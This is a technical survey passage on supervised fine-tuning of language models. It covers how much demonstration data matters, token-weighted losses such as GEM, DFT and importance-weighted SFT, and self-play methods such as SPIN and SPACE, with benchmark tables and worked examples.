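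Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the question given to LIMA's crowd workers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model 0.24%. GPT-4o evidently favoured chatty explanations over terse correct solutions. It did favour the more accurate model on the multi-hop questions, so preference judgements don't always mislead, but they are a poor way to find out whether more data improves reasoning.

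### Format, facts and reasoning

Different abilities should improve at different rates as demonstrations are added. In a consistent dataset, every demonstration has the same format, so after the first hundred or so, the rest mostly repeat what the model has already learned about format. A demonstration about one event hardly helps with questions about another, so the number of facts a model learns should grow roughly with the number it is shown. Reasoning probably falls between the two, because problems share methods, but a larger set also contains methods and combinations of methods that a smaller one lacks.

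An analysis of wrong answers supports this for format and reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors of models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all of the available demonstrations. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 demonstrations and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They also found that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors. In mathematics, however, the difference was small (an r² of 0.98 against 0.93), and there were only four training levels, so the error counts are better evidence than the correlations.

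To test factual knowledge, the researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each event, then asked a harder question that required the same fact, such as who the father of the year's most-streamed artist is. They repeated this with a copy of the model that had first learned multi-hop reasoning from 2,700 demonstrations containing none of the new facts.

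| Accuracy on the harder questions | Before | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Model first trained on multi-hop reasoning | 27% | 55% | 71% |

SFT can therefore add facts that pretraining could not have supplied, although the models still often misstated the events. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which includes the word "almost". Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new knowledge, but the table supports this less clearly. Fine-tuning on the events raised accuracy by 25 points for the pretrained model and by 28 for the model with reasoning practice, a negligible difference with 100 questions. The practice made a large difference only when the event was in the prompt, where the gains were 22 and 44 points, so it seems to have helped the model mainly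 to use facts it was given.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly distinguishes style from reasoning. It finds that much of the change from fine-tuning occurs in a small set of stylistic tokens, but suggests that reasoning is less superficial than earlier work implied.

Whether these results refute the hypothesis depends on what counts as having a capability. A model that solves more problems after 7,000 demonstrations may have learned new reasoning or become better at applying the reasoning it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues mention both possibilities, but accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

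### How much information fine-tuning adds

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make the dispute measurable. They define the complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that level. The program may use a pretrained model's weights, which don't count toward its length. The hypothesis then becomes that, for many tasks, access to a pretrained model reduces the program needed from very long to short.

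Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers built such programs in three ways: by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, by storing a small set of changes to the weights, and by storing demonstrations and fine-tuning on them. For the third, they compressed the demonstrations using the model itself, which takes about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A demonstration therefore takes roughly as many bits as its SFT loss, measured in bits just before the model trains on it.

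On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Unaided, none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6%. A program about 275 times as long, at roughly 151 kilobytes, reached 78.4%, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

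These results explain how both sides could be right. A strong pretrained model needs very little information to reach most of its final performance, but the last few points can require vastly more. The smaller SmolLM3, for example, levelled off on GSM8K only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled threshold for how short a program must be, or how well it must perform, for the adaptation to count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and performance.

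The bit counts don't translate directly into numbers of demonstrations. The shortest programs mostly used prompts rather than fine-tuning, and a small set of weight changes may come from training on a large dataset, whose size the count ignores. There is also some evidence that SmolLM3's full post-training did more than make existing ability accessible with few bits. It raised the best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, a score no program in the experiment had obtained from the pretrained model. But the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, and the search may have missed a better program.

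### Small sets of reasoning demonstrations

Two projects in early 2025 obtained strong mathematical results from about a thousand demonstrations, which is surprising if reasoning needs more data than format. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with long reasoning traces written by a Gemini model. The model's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gain is seven more problems solved. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on 817 demonstrations.

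In both cases, the model already knew a lot of mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned and solved 84% of MATH500 before Muennighoff and colleagues began. *LIMO* argues that a few hundred demonstrations can suffice if pretraining has supplied enough knowledge of the subject and the demonstrations show good chains of reasoning. The fitted curves of Raghavendra and colleagues suggest how much knowledge from pretraining matters. With 1,000 GSM8K demonstrations, they give 48% for Llama-3-8B but only 15% for the older Llama-2-7B. However, *LIMO*'s account has no independent measure of "enough" knowledge, so one can attribute any failure to a lack of it.

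Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on their full pool of 59,000 demonstrations and found no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. This looks like LIMA's plateau, but on a test of correctness. However, the Gemini model that wrote the traces scored only 60.0% on AIME, so more of its traces may not have helped much. A model the same size as theirs that learned from 800,000 demonstrations by the stronger DeepSeek R1 reached 72.6%. The two models differ in both the teacher and the number of demonstrations, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 demonstrations could achieve the same result.

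### Choosing the demonstrations

Muennighoff and colleagues selected their 1,000 demonstrations in stages. They first removed those with technical faults or bad formatting, which left 51,581. They then dropped every problem that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. Finally, they picked a branch of mathematics or science at random, drew a problem from it, favoring long reasoning traces, and repeated this until they had 1,000 problems from 50 fields. They did not require correct answers, and a grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions. Choosing at random, or only for length or diversity, made AIME results about 30% worse on average. The full pool did no better than the careful selection, so selection here substituted for a much larger set.

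Another criterion, perplexity, takes fewer resources to measure. It is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, so a model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the model. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) examined this criterion in 1,070 training runs. They fine-tuned 12 pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters on 10 datasets, usually with 1,000 demonstrations from each, and reported results on 12 benchmarks, mainly for 10 of the models.

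Datasets with lower perplexity under the pretrained model tended to produce larger gains. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with gains (0.112), although mathematics data did help with mathematics and coding data with coding. LIMA's carefully chosen demonstrations did not substantially outperform samples of the same size from Alpaca and UltraChat, both written by models. This weakens the claim that LIMA's success came from careful curation, at least for models of this size.

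In three of the models, Harada and colleagues also compared 1,000 demonstrations with 20,000 and found no consistent advantage for the larger number. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the power laws, which describe training and testing on the same task. Here the models trained on each dataset were tested on a broad range of benchmarks, most of which covered other tasks, and losses on some could offset gains on others.

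The perplexity result is a correlation across ten datasets that also differ in subject, length and style, so it doesn't establish that a developer should pick the most predictable demonstrations within a single dataset. Taken to the extreme, that rule would select responses the model would have written anyway, from which it can learn little. The rule is compatible in principle with the practice in *s1* of keeping only problems the model fails to solve, though the two seem to conflict. A model may assign high probability to every sentence of a solution and still be unable to produce the solution itself.

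Researchers also disagree about diversity. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) survey selection methods in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*. They describe experiments in which the complexity of the demonstrations mattered most, followed by their quality, while added diversity brought diminishing returns. Zhou and colleagues had prioritized diversity and quality. The survey also covers work suggesting that relevance to the intended use is the best criterion when that use differs from the available data, and that difficulty is best when the developer has the resources for a large set.

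## Changing the loss while keeping the data fixed

Replacing the SFT loss with another function of the same token probabilities is the least compute-intensive way to get more from a fixed set of demonstrations. Training still needs no sampled responses or reward model, so it takes about as much compute as SFT. The new loss changes how strongly each demonstrated token affects the model's updates, or which other tokens lose probability.

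### GEM and the variety of responses

Each SFT update shifts probability from all other tokens to the demonstrated one. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to two features of this rule. First, it penalises every alternative, including good ones. If a demonstration reads "I like coffee", the word "tea" loses probability although it would fit just as well. Second, the rule keeps pushing the demonstrated token's probability towards 1.

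Their simplest remedy takes probability only from the model's current favourite, and stops once the demonstrated token is the favourite. The full method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), smooths this out. It sharpens the model's probabilities p_k into weights

q_k = p_k^(1/β) / Σᵢ pᵢ^(1/β), with β between 0 and 1

and then, holding these weights constant, minimises

L_GEM = Σ_k q_k log p_k − log p_y

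where y is the demonstrated token. The derivatives have the same form as in SFT, with q in place of p. Setting β to 1 gives SFT back, and letting it approach 0 gives the simple remedy.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator prefers "Yes" (50%) and "Indeed" (30%) to "Certainly" (20%), but the only answer in the training set opens with "Certainly". With β at 0.7, the value used in the main experiments, GEM's first update pushes "Certainly" up by 0.85, close to SFT's 0.80. If training then brings "Certainly" to 90%, leaving 7% for "Yes" and 3% for "Indeed", SFT still pushes it up by 0.10, but GEM does so by only 0.03. GEM therefore slows down much earlier, but at this β it never quite stops, so enough epochs would still move all the probability to "Certainly".

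Li, Chen and colleagues prove that if the data covered the expert's whole distribution, GEM would minimise the reverse KL minus a bonus for entropy. The solution is proportional to the expert's probabilities raised to the power β. For the three openings this gives 45%, 31% and 24%, slightly flatter than the demonstrator's distribution. The proof requires every possible response to have some probability in the data, and a dataset with one response per prompt falls far short of that.

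In the main experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses. The entropy of the model's output was 0.42 after SFT and 0.76 after GEM. With one attempt per question, the two models did about equally well. In chat, SFT scored 24.5 and GEM 24.9, and on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, SFT scored 32.7 and GEM 32.6. With 100 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 75.5% of the HumanEval problems at least once, and the GEM model solved 82.5%. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat answers, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than SFT's.

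GEM also reduced forgetting. The average score over six benchmarks fell by 1.5 points after SFT and by 0.3 after GEM. Li, Chen and colleagues link this to the weights having moved a smaller distance, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that such distances predict forgetting rather poorly, so I trust the measurements more than the explanation.

These results are weak evidence about training on a few hundred demonstrations, because UltraFeedback is much larger. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that SFT reduces a model's output diversity most on small datasets, which is where GEM should help most. It also describes focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, as an underused alternative. With γ = 2, focal loss keeps 1% of the cross-entropy loss on a token with probability 0.9 and 98% on a token with probability 0.01.

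### The hidden weight in the SFT gradient

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) goes in nearly the opposite direction from focal loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. By the chain rule, the gradient of the SFT loss on a response y is

∇L_SFT = −∇ log π_θ(y|x) = −[1 / π_θ(y|x)] ∇π_θ(y|x)

Reinforcement learning instead samples responses y′ from the model and averages r(x, y′) ∇ log π_θ(y′|x), where r is the reward. The SFT gradient fits this pattern if one writes it as

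∇L_SFT = −E[ (1 / π_θ(y′|x)) × 1[y′ = y] × ∇ log π_θ(y′|x) ]

The expectation is over the model's responses, and 1[y′ = y] equals 1 when the sampled response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Averaging weights each response's term by its probability, which cancels the probability in the denominator and leaves the ordinary SFT gradient. On this reading, SFT is reinforcement learning with a reward for exact copying, divided by the model's probability of producing the copied response. Wu and colleagues blame that division for unstable training and poor generalisation.

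DFT cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

L_DFT = −Σⱼ sg(pⱼ) log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of the j-th demonstrated token, and sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the factor as a constant. The gradient is then −Σⱼ ∇pⱼ, so DFT in effect maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
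|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on ∇p in SFT, 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Weight on ∇p in DFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push on the token's score in SFT, 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Push on the token's score in DFT, p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Even with a weight of 100, the push on a score never exceeds 1, because the effect of a score on p is proportional to p. The bottom two rows matter more in practice. SFT pushes the token at 0.01 about ten times as hard as the token at 0.9, while DFT pushes it about a ninth as hard, so DFT has little effect on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

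*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes each loss by the distribution towards which a single update pulls the model. In SFT, the target probability for the demonstrated token is always 1. In DFT, it is about 0.02 if the token's current probability is 0.01, and 0.99 if it is 0.9. DFT therefore does little to prevent overconfidence in tokens that already have high probability. Wu and colleagues found that, after DFT, more training tokens had probabilities at the highest and lowest levels.

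DFT can also reduce variety even when the data are plentiful. Suppose the demonstrator opens 50% of answers with "Yes", 30% with "Indeed" and 20% with "Certainly". With enough examples, SFT reproduces those proportions. DFT maximises 0.5 times the model's probability of "Yes" plus 0.3 times that of "Indeed" and 0.2 times that of "Certainly", and this sum is highest when the model always opens with "Yes".

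### Results and a failure of dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics demonstrations and tested them on five benchmarks. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. DFT beat SFT for all five models, though the margin was small for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which scored 4.7% with DFT and 3.2% with SFT. They also trained models on 10,000 UltraFeedback responses and tested them on programming. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

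Part of the gain in mathematics may come from sampling the answers at a temperature of 1.0, which draws each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. A loss that concentrates probability on likely tokens makes random slips in a long solution less common, even if the model has learned no more mathematics. Taking the most probable token at each step would remove this advantage.

The derivation doesn't fully explain the success either. It concerns whole responses, but only the version that weights each token separately worked well. When Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by the probability of the whole response, accuracy was 15.8%, no better than before training. A 300-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which reduces its gradient to almost nothing.

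DFT failed on factual questions. Training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% with SFT but lowered it to 30.1% with DFT. The model assigns low probability to most tokens in a fact it has not learned, and DFT gives such tokens very little weight.

### How much the model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, examined this failure more systematically. They put SFT and DFT into one family of losses,

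f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

which pushes the demonstrated token's score by p^α(1 − p). As α approaches 0 the loss becomes −log p, the SFT loss, and α = 1 gives the same gradient as DFT. At α = 10, a token with probability 0.5 gets a push of only 0.0005, so training relies almost entirely on tokens that the model already strongly expects.

They estimated how much a model already knew about a task by measuring the average probability it gave to the demonstrated tokens before training. The three main tasks were mathematics, medical questions, and puzzles with words drawn in text characters, the last of which they believe do not appear in pretraining data.

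| Task and model | Average probability before training | Score before training | SFT (−log p) | DFT-type loss (−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.8% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% |

On the puzzles, the model trained with the −p loss gave no correct answers, even after 40,000 demonstrations. SFT also did better in seven languages with little training data, scoring 16.1% against 11.5% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. In programming, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was already strong, the −p loss beat SFT by 77.8% to 74.7%, a much smaller lead than in mathematics. The programming and mathematics tests both used a temperature of 1.0.

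In a further experiment, Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the SFT loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then reached 32.0%, almost the same as with −p. The gain in mathematics evidently comes from learning less from improbable tokens, perhaps because many of them were arbitrary choices of wording or mistakes in the demonstrations.

For general instructions, they trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 140,000 examples and had a judge compare the answers. The −p model's length-adjusted win rate against the SFT model was 41.0% at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They take this as evidence that stronger models benefit more from −p. But they used a learning rate 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, so size may not be the only cause.

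The −p loss seems to help most when the model knows the subject and the demonstrations contain errors. Prior knowledge alone was not enough to give −p an advantage on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Qwen2.5-14B already scored above 80%, yet SFT on 5,000 correctly labelled examples reached 95.0%, against 93.4% for −p. After the researchers corrupted some of the labels, SFT fell to 27.0% and −p only to 91.6%. Their theorem about which loss makes faster initial progress also assumes a suitable rate of wrong labels.

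A small, carefully written set will often have neither property. If it is meant to teach an unfamiliar voice, the most informative tokens are likely to be those to which the model assigns low probability. Wu and colleagues found that the least probable tokens after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation, and suggested that models need not fit these closely. That is reasonable for mathematics, but the choice of connecting words and punctuation is a large part of a writer's style. Developers can at least check the average probability the model assigns to their demonstrations before choosing a loss, as Li, Qiu and colleagues recommend.

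### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at a different weight. They assume that a reference policy, π_ref, produced a pool of responses and that someone kept the good ones. If a good response earns a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, the expected reward of the model in training is

J(θ) = E[ (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) × reward ]

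with the average over the reference policy's responses. Any positive number z satisfies z ≥ 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio turns the right-hand side into the SFT objective on the good responses, plus a constant. SFT therefore maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact while the two policies agree and loosens as they separate: at a ratio of 5, it gives 2.6.

To tighten it, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) minimises

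L_iw = −[q(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] log π_θ(y|x)

where q is a distribution that the developer chooses, normally close to the current model. At the start every weight is about 1, as in SFT. A response whose probability has since doubled counts twice as much, so training increasingly favours the demonstrations that the model is learning fastest. Unlike DFT, the method does not penalise a token merely for having been improbable at the start.

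The weights can become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg restrict them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the limits as 0.2 and 1.8, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ties q to the base model to stabilise training. The method also keeps a second model in memory. π_ref is unknown for human-written demonstrations, so Qin and Springenberg suggest approximating it by first running SFT on the full dataset. With a few hundred demonstrations, that approximation could overfit.

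Their headline result does come from a small set. The model card on Hugging Face compares iw-SFT with s1.1-32B, a successor to the s1 model, each trained on 1,000 examples. iw-SFT scored higher on AIME 2024 (66.7% against 56.7%, or three more problems out of 30) and on the hardest subset of GPQA (64.1% against 63.6%). It scored lower on the first half of AIME 2025 (53.3% against 60.0%, or one fewer problem out of 15) and on MATH500 (94.8% against 95.4%). These differences are too small and mixed to establish an advantage.

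### Later comparisons

Wu and colleagues ran iw-SFT on their 100,000 mathematics demonstrations, for one epoch:

| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 9.8% | 14.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.0% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6% | 39.6% | 37.2% |

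Both methods gained most on the Qwen models, which were already specialised in mathematics before fine-tuning. Their ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because the same paper elsewhere reports 30.7% for DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, close to iw-SFT's score.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether the gains extend beyond the training domain. On GPQA, DFT scored lower than SFT in each of three settings (27.7% vs. 31.7%, 30.4% vs. 32.8%, and 26.6% vs. 30.6%). In two of them, DFT left the model worse than before fine-tuning. Importance weighting beat SFT by six points in one setting and scored lower in the other two. These results come from a single benchmark, but they don't support the claim that DFT always generalises better than SFT.

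*InfoSFT* (2026) proposes another way to weight tokens in the loss, which aims to fit the expert's full distribution of responses instead of the one response in the dataset. That is the right aim for a small dataset, but a single response per prompt contains little information about what else the expert might have written.

### Noise, prompt loss and low-rank updates

Simpler regularisers keep the SFT loss but make it harder for the model to fit the demonstrations exactly. During training, *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate of LLaMA-2-7B trained on Alpaca from 29.8% to 64.7%. With three newer training datasets, the gains were 8% to 10%.

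NEFTune was less impressive as a baseline in the GEM experiments. NEFTune barely changed the entropy (0.43 against 0.42) or the share of programming problems solved within 100 attempts (75.6% against 75.5%). It did well in chat, which Li, Chen and colleagues attribute partly to longer answers. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, raised the share of programming problems solved only to 76.6% and did not improve chat performance.

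Developers can also apply the loss to the prompt, adding −log π_θ(x) to the usual −log π_θ(y|x). This gives the model more text to learn from when responses are short, but it trains the model to write prompts, which most developers don't want.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A smaller change may protect old abilities, but it can also prevent the model from learning the new task. In one comparison in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.5% before training, 37.8% after ordinary SFT and 35.2% after LoRA.

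## Training the model to tell demonstrations from its own responses

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the model answers every training prompt and is then trained to make the demonstration more probable relative to its own answer. This brings the mistakes the model makes when generating text on its own into training. A loss that only reweights demonstrated tokens can't correct those mistakes directly because it doesn't use the model's own output. SPIN requires no further demonstrations, judge or separate reward model, though generating the answers takes time.

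### How SPIN works

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model, π_t, writes a response y′ to each training prompt x.
2. The demonstration y and the response y′ form a preference pair, with the demonstration as the preferred response.
3. Training minimises the loss below, averaged over the pairs.
4. The trained model becomes π_{t+1} and writes new responses for the next round.

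L_SPIN(θ) = log(1 + e^(−g)), where g = λ log [π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − λ log [π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)]

This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and the previous round's model as the reference. However, SPIN uses no judge and assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's own response.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* gives an example in which a user asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a caveat about having no current data and identifies buses as historically the most popular. The model's own answer gives percentages that are probably made up: 55% drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. After training on such pairs, the model's answer included a caveat about lacking recent statistics and described the options without percentages.

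The same paper derives the loss from a game between two players. One player scores responses and tries to give demonstrations higher scores than the opponent's responses. The opponent then updates its policy to maximize its average score minus λ times the policy's KL divergence from π_t. This is the standard reward objective with π_t as the reference model. If the scores have the form λ log [π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x)], the policy that maximizes this objective is π_θ, so a single training run updates both players.

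If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, and the data contain the demonstrator's full distribution π_E, the new model is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) × [π_E(y|x) / π_t(y|x)]^(1/λ)

Suppose there are two possible responses. The model gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), and the demonstrator gives them (0.9, 0.1). With λ = 2, each new probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the old probability and the demonstrator's. The first round gives (0.75, 0.25) and the second gives about (0.84, 0.16). Later rounds move closer to (0.9, 0.1), which is also the target of SFT.

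With λ = 1, the model would reach the target in one round, and with a smaller λ it would overshoot. At λ = 0.1, the value used in all but the last round of the main experiment, the first exact update would make the odds 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The next update would overshoot even further in the other direction. Real training must be stopping far short of the exact minimum, partly because of a low learning rate and only two epochs per round. The formula therefore shows where SPIN is heading, but not how it behaves with practical settings.

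### What the original experiment found

The researchers tested SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and used only the first exchange of each dialogue. The dataset's responses came from OpenAI models rather than people. From the second round on, the training set also included the previous round's pairs. They compared SPIN with a model trained from the same starting point with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

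| Score (%) | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8k | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| SPIN, 1 round | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, 2 rounds | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, 3 rounds | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
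| SPIN, 4 rounds | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, 4 rounds, then DPO | 66.47 | 60.07 | 78.06 | 37.98 | 86.17 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

More than three quarters of SPIN's total gain came from higher scores on GSM8k and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The MMLU score fell slightly.

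Only GSM8k requires the model to write an answer; the other five are multiple-choice tests. MT-Bench provides better evidence of the quality of the model's writing, since a judge model grades its answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The score rose from 5.94 to 6.46 after one round, 6.65 after two and 6.78 after three.

The average in the table rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. The researchers conclude that the model was approaching a limit. This is plausible, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. Both changes make updates smaller, so the last gain might have been small even if the model still had more to learn.

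Generating new responses seems to matter. When the researchers kept training on the first round's pairs, most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and further epochs never reached the level of the second round. All four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and generating responses took only about six of those hours.

SPIN used no preference judgements, yet its average score overtook DPO's after two rounds. Such judgements can still help, since adding DPO after the fourth round raised the TruthfulQA score by another 5.17 points and the Winogrande score by 4.34. SPIN also trained on fresh responses over several rounds, while DPO had one run on a fixed set of pairs, so some of SPIN's advantage may come from the fresh responses rather than from the demonstrations.

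### Generating responses more often

Li and colleagues arrived at almost the same algorithm through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. They look for the reward whose best policy, under the usual KL penalty, makes the demonstrations most probable. If the policy's own probabilities express this reward, as in DPO, training should follow the direction

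∇ log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − ∇ log [π_θ(ỹ|x) / π_ref(ỹ|x)]

where ỹ is a sample from the current model. SPIN's samples are current only at the start of a round and become outdated as training proceeds. Implicit reward fine-tuning (IRFT) lets the developer choose how often to replace them, and SPIN is the special case in which the model generates responses once every two epochs. In practice, IRFT also uses SPIN's logistic loss. More frequent generation isn't obviously better, since with new samples at every step and no logistic function the second term averages to zero, leaving only the SFT gradient.

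Li and colleagues tested different schedules on the same zephyr model, again with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, and on the much smaller Pythia-1.4B. The scores are averages over the same six benchmarks:

| Epochs in total | Times the model generated responses | Zephyr-7B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.48 | 37.27 |
| 2 | 1 (one SPIN round) | 60.32 | 37.35 |
| 2 | 5 | 60.71 | 37.36 |
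| 2 | 8 | 59.85 | 37.43 |
| 4 | 2 (two SPIN rounds) | 61.02 | 37.18 |
| 4 | 10 | 61.03 | 37.69 |
| 4 | 16 | 60.25 | 37.57 |

For zephyr, IRFT's best score was 0.01 points higher than the score after two SPIN rounds, and the schedules that generated responses most often did worse than SPIN. On Pythia, no schedule changed the average by as much as half a point. These results give little reason to prefer any schedule, though Li and colleagues recommend generating responses about five times per two epochs and suggest that doing so more often adds variance.

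Two rounds of SPIN improved zephyr's average by 3.98 points in the first study but by only 1.54 in the second. Part of the difference arises because the studies used different measures for TruthfulQA. On GSM8k, SPIN reached nearly the same score in both studies, 35.78% in the first and 35.56% in the second, but the starting model scored 26.76% in the first and 31.92% in the second. Some of the original gain may therefore depend on the starting model's low score in the first study.

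In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise a bad response without having seen one labelled as bad. They trained Pythia-1.4B only on the preferred responses in a set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, while the IRFT model favoured the preferred one. Training against the model's own samples evidently taught it something about other poor responses too, at least in this small model.

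### When the demonstration becomes less probable

SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, one for the demonstration and one for the model's own response. It can therefore fall while the demonstration becomes less probable, provided the model's response loses probability faster. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this in the first round of SPIN on Mistral-7B. The implicit rewards of the demonstrations and of the model's responses both declined, and the gap between them grew only because the rewards of the model's responses declined more.

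Their remedy treats each response separately. With r(y) = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] and equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, the SPACE loss is

L_SPACE(θ) = −log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′))

This is the usual loss for a classifier that has to label each response as a demonstration or a sample. The first term falls only if the demonstration becomes more probable, whatever happens to the sample. Two possible outcomes of training show the difference:

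| Change in probability | SPIN loss (λ = 0.1) | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Demonstration doubles, sample halves | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Demonstration halves, sample falls to 1% of its old value | 0.52 | 1.11 |

SPIN's loss is lowest in the last row, even though the model in that row has become less likely to write the demonstration. SPACE's loss is lowest in the second row. In the Mistral-7B experiment, the implicit reward of the demonstrations rose under SPACE, as intended.

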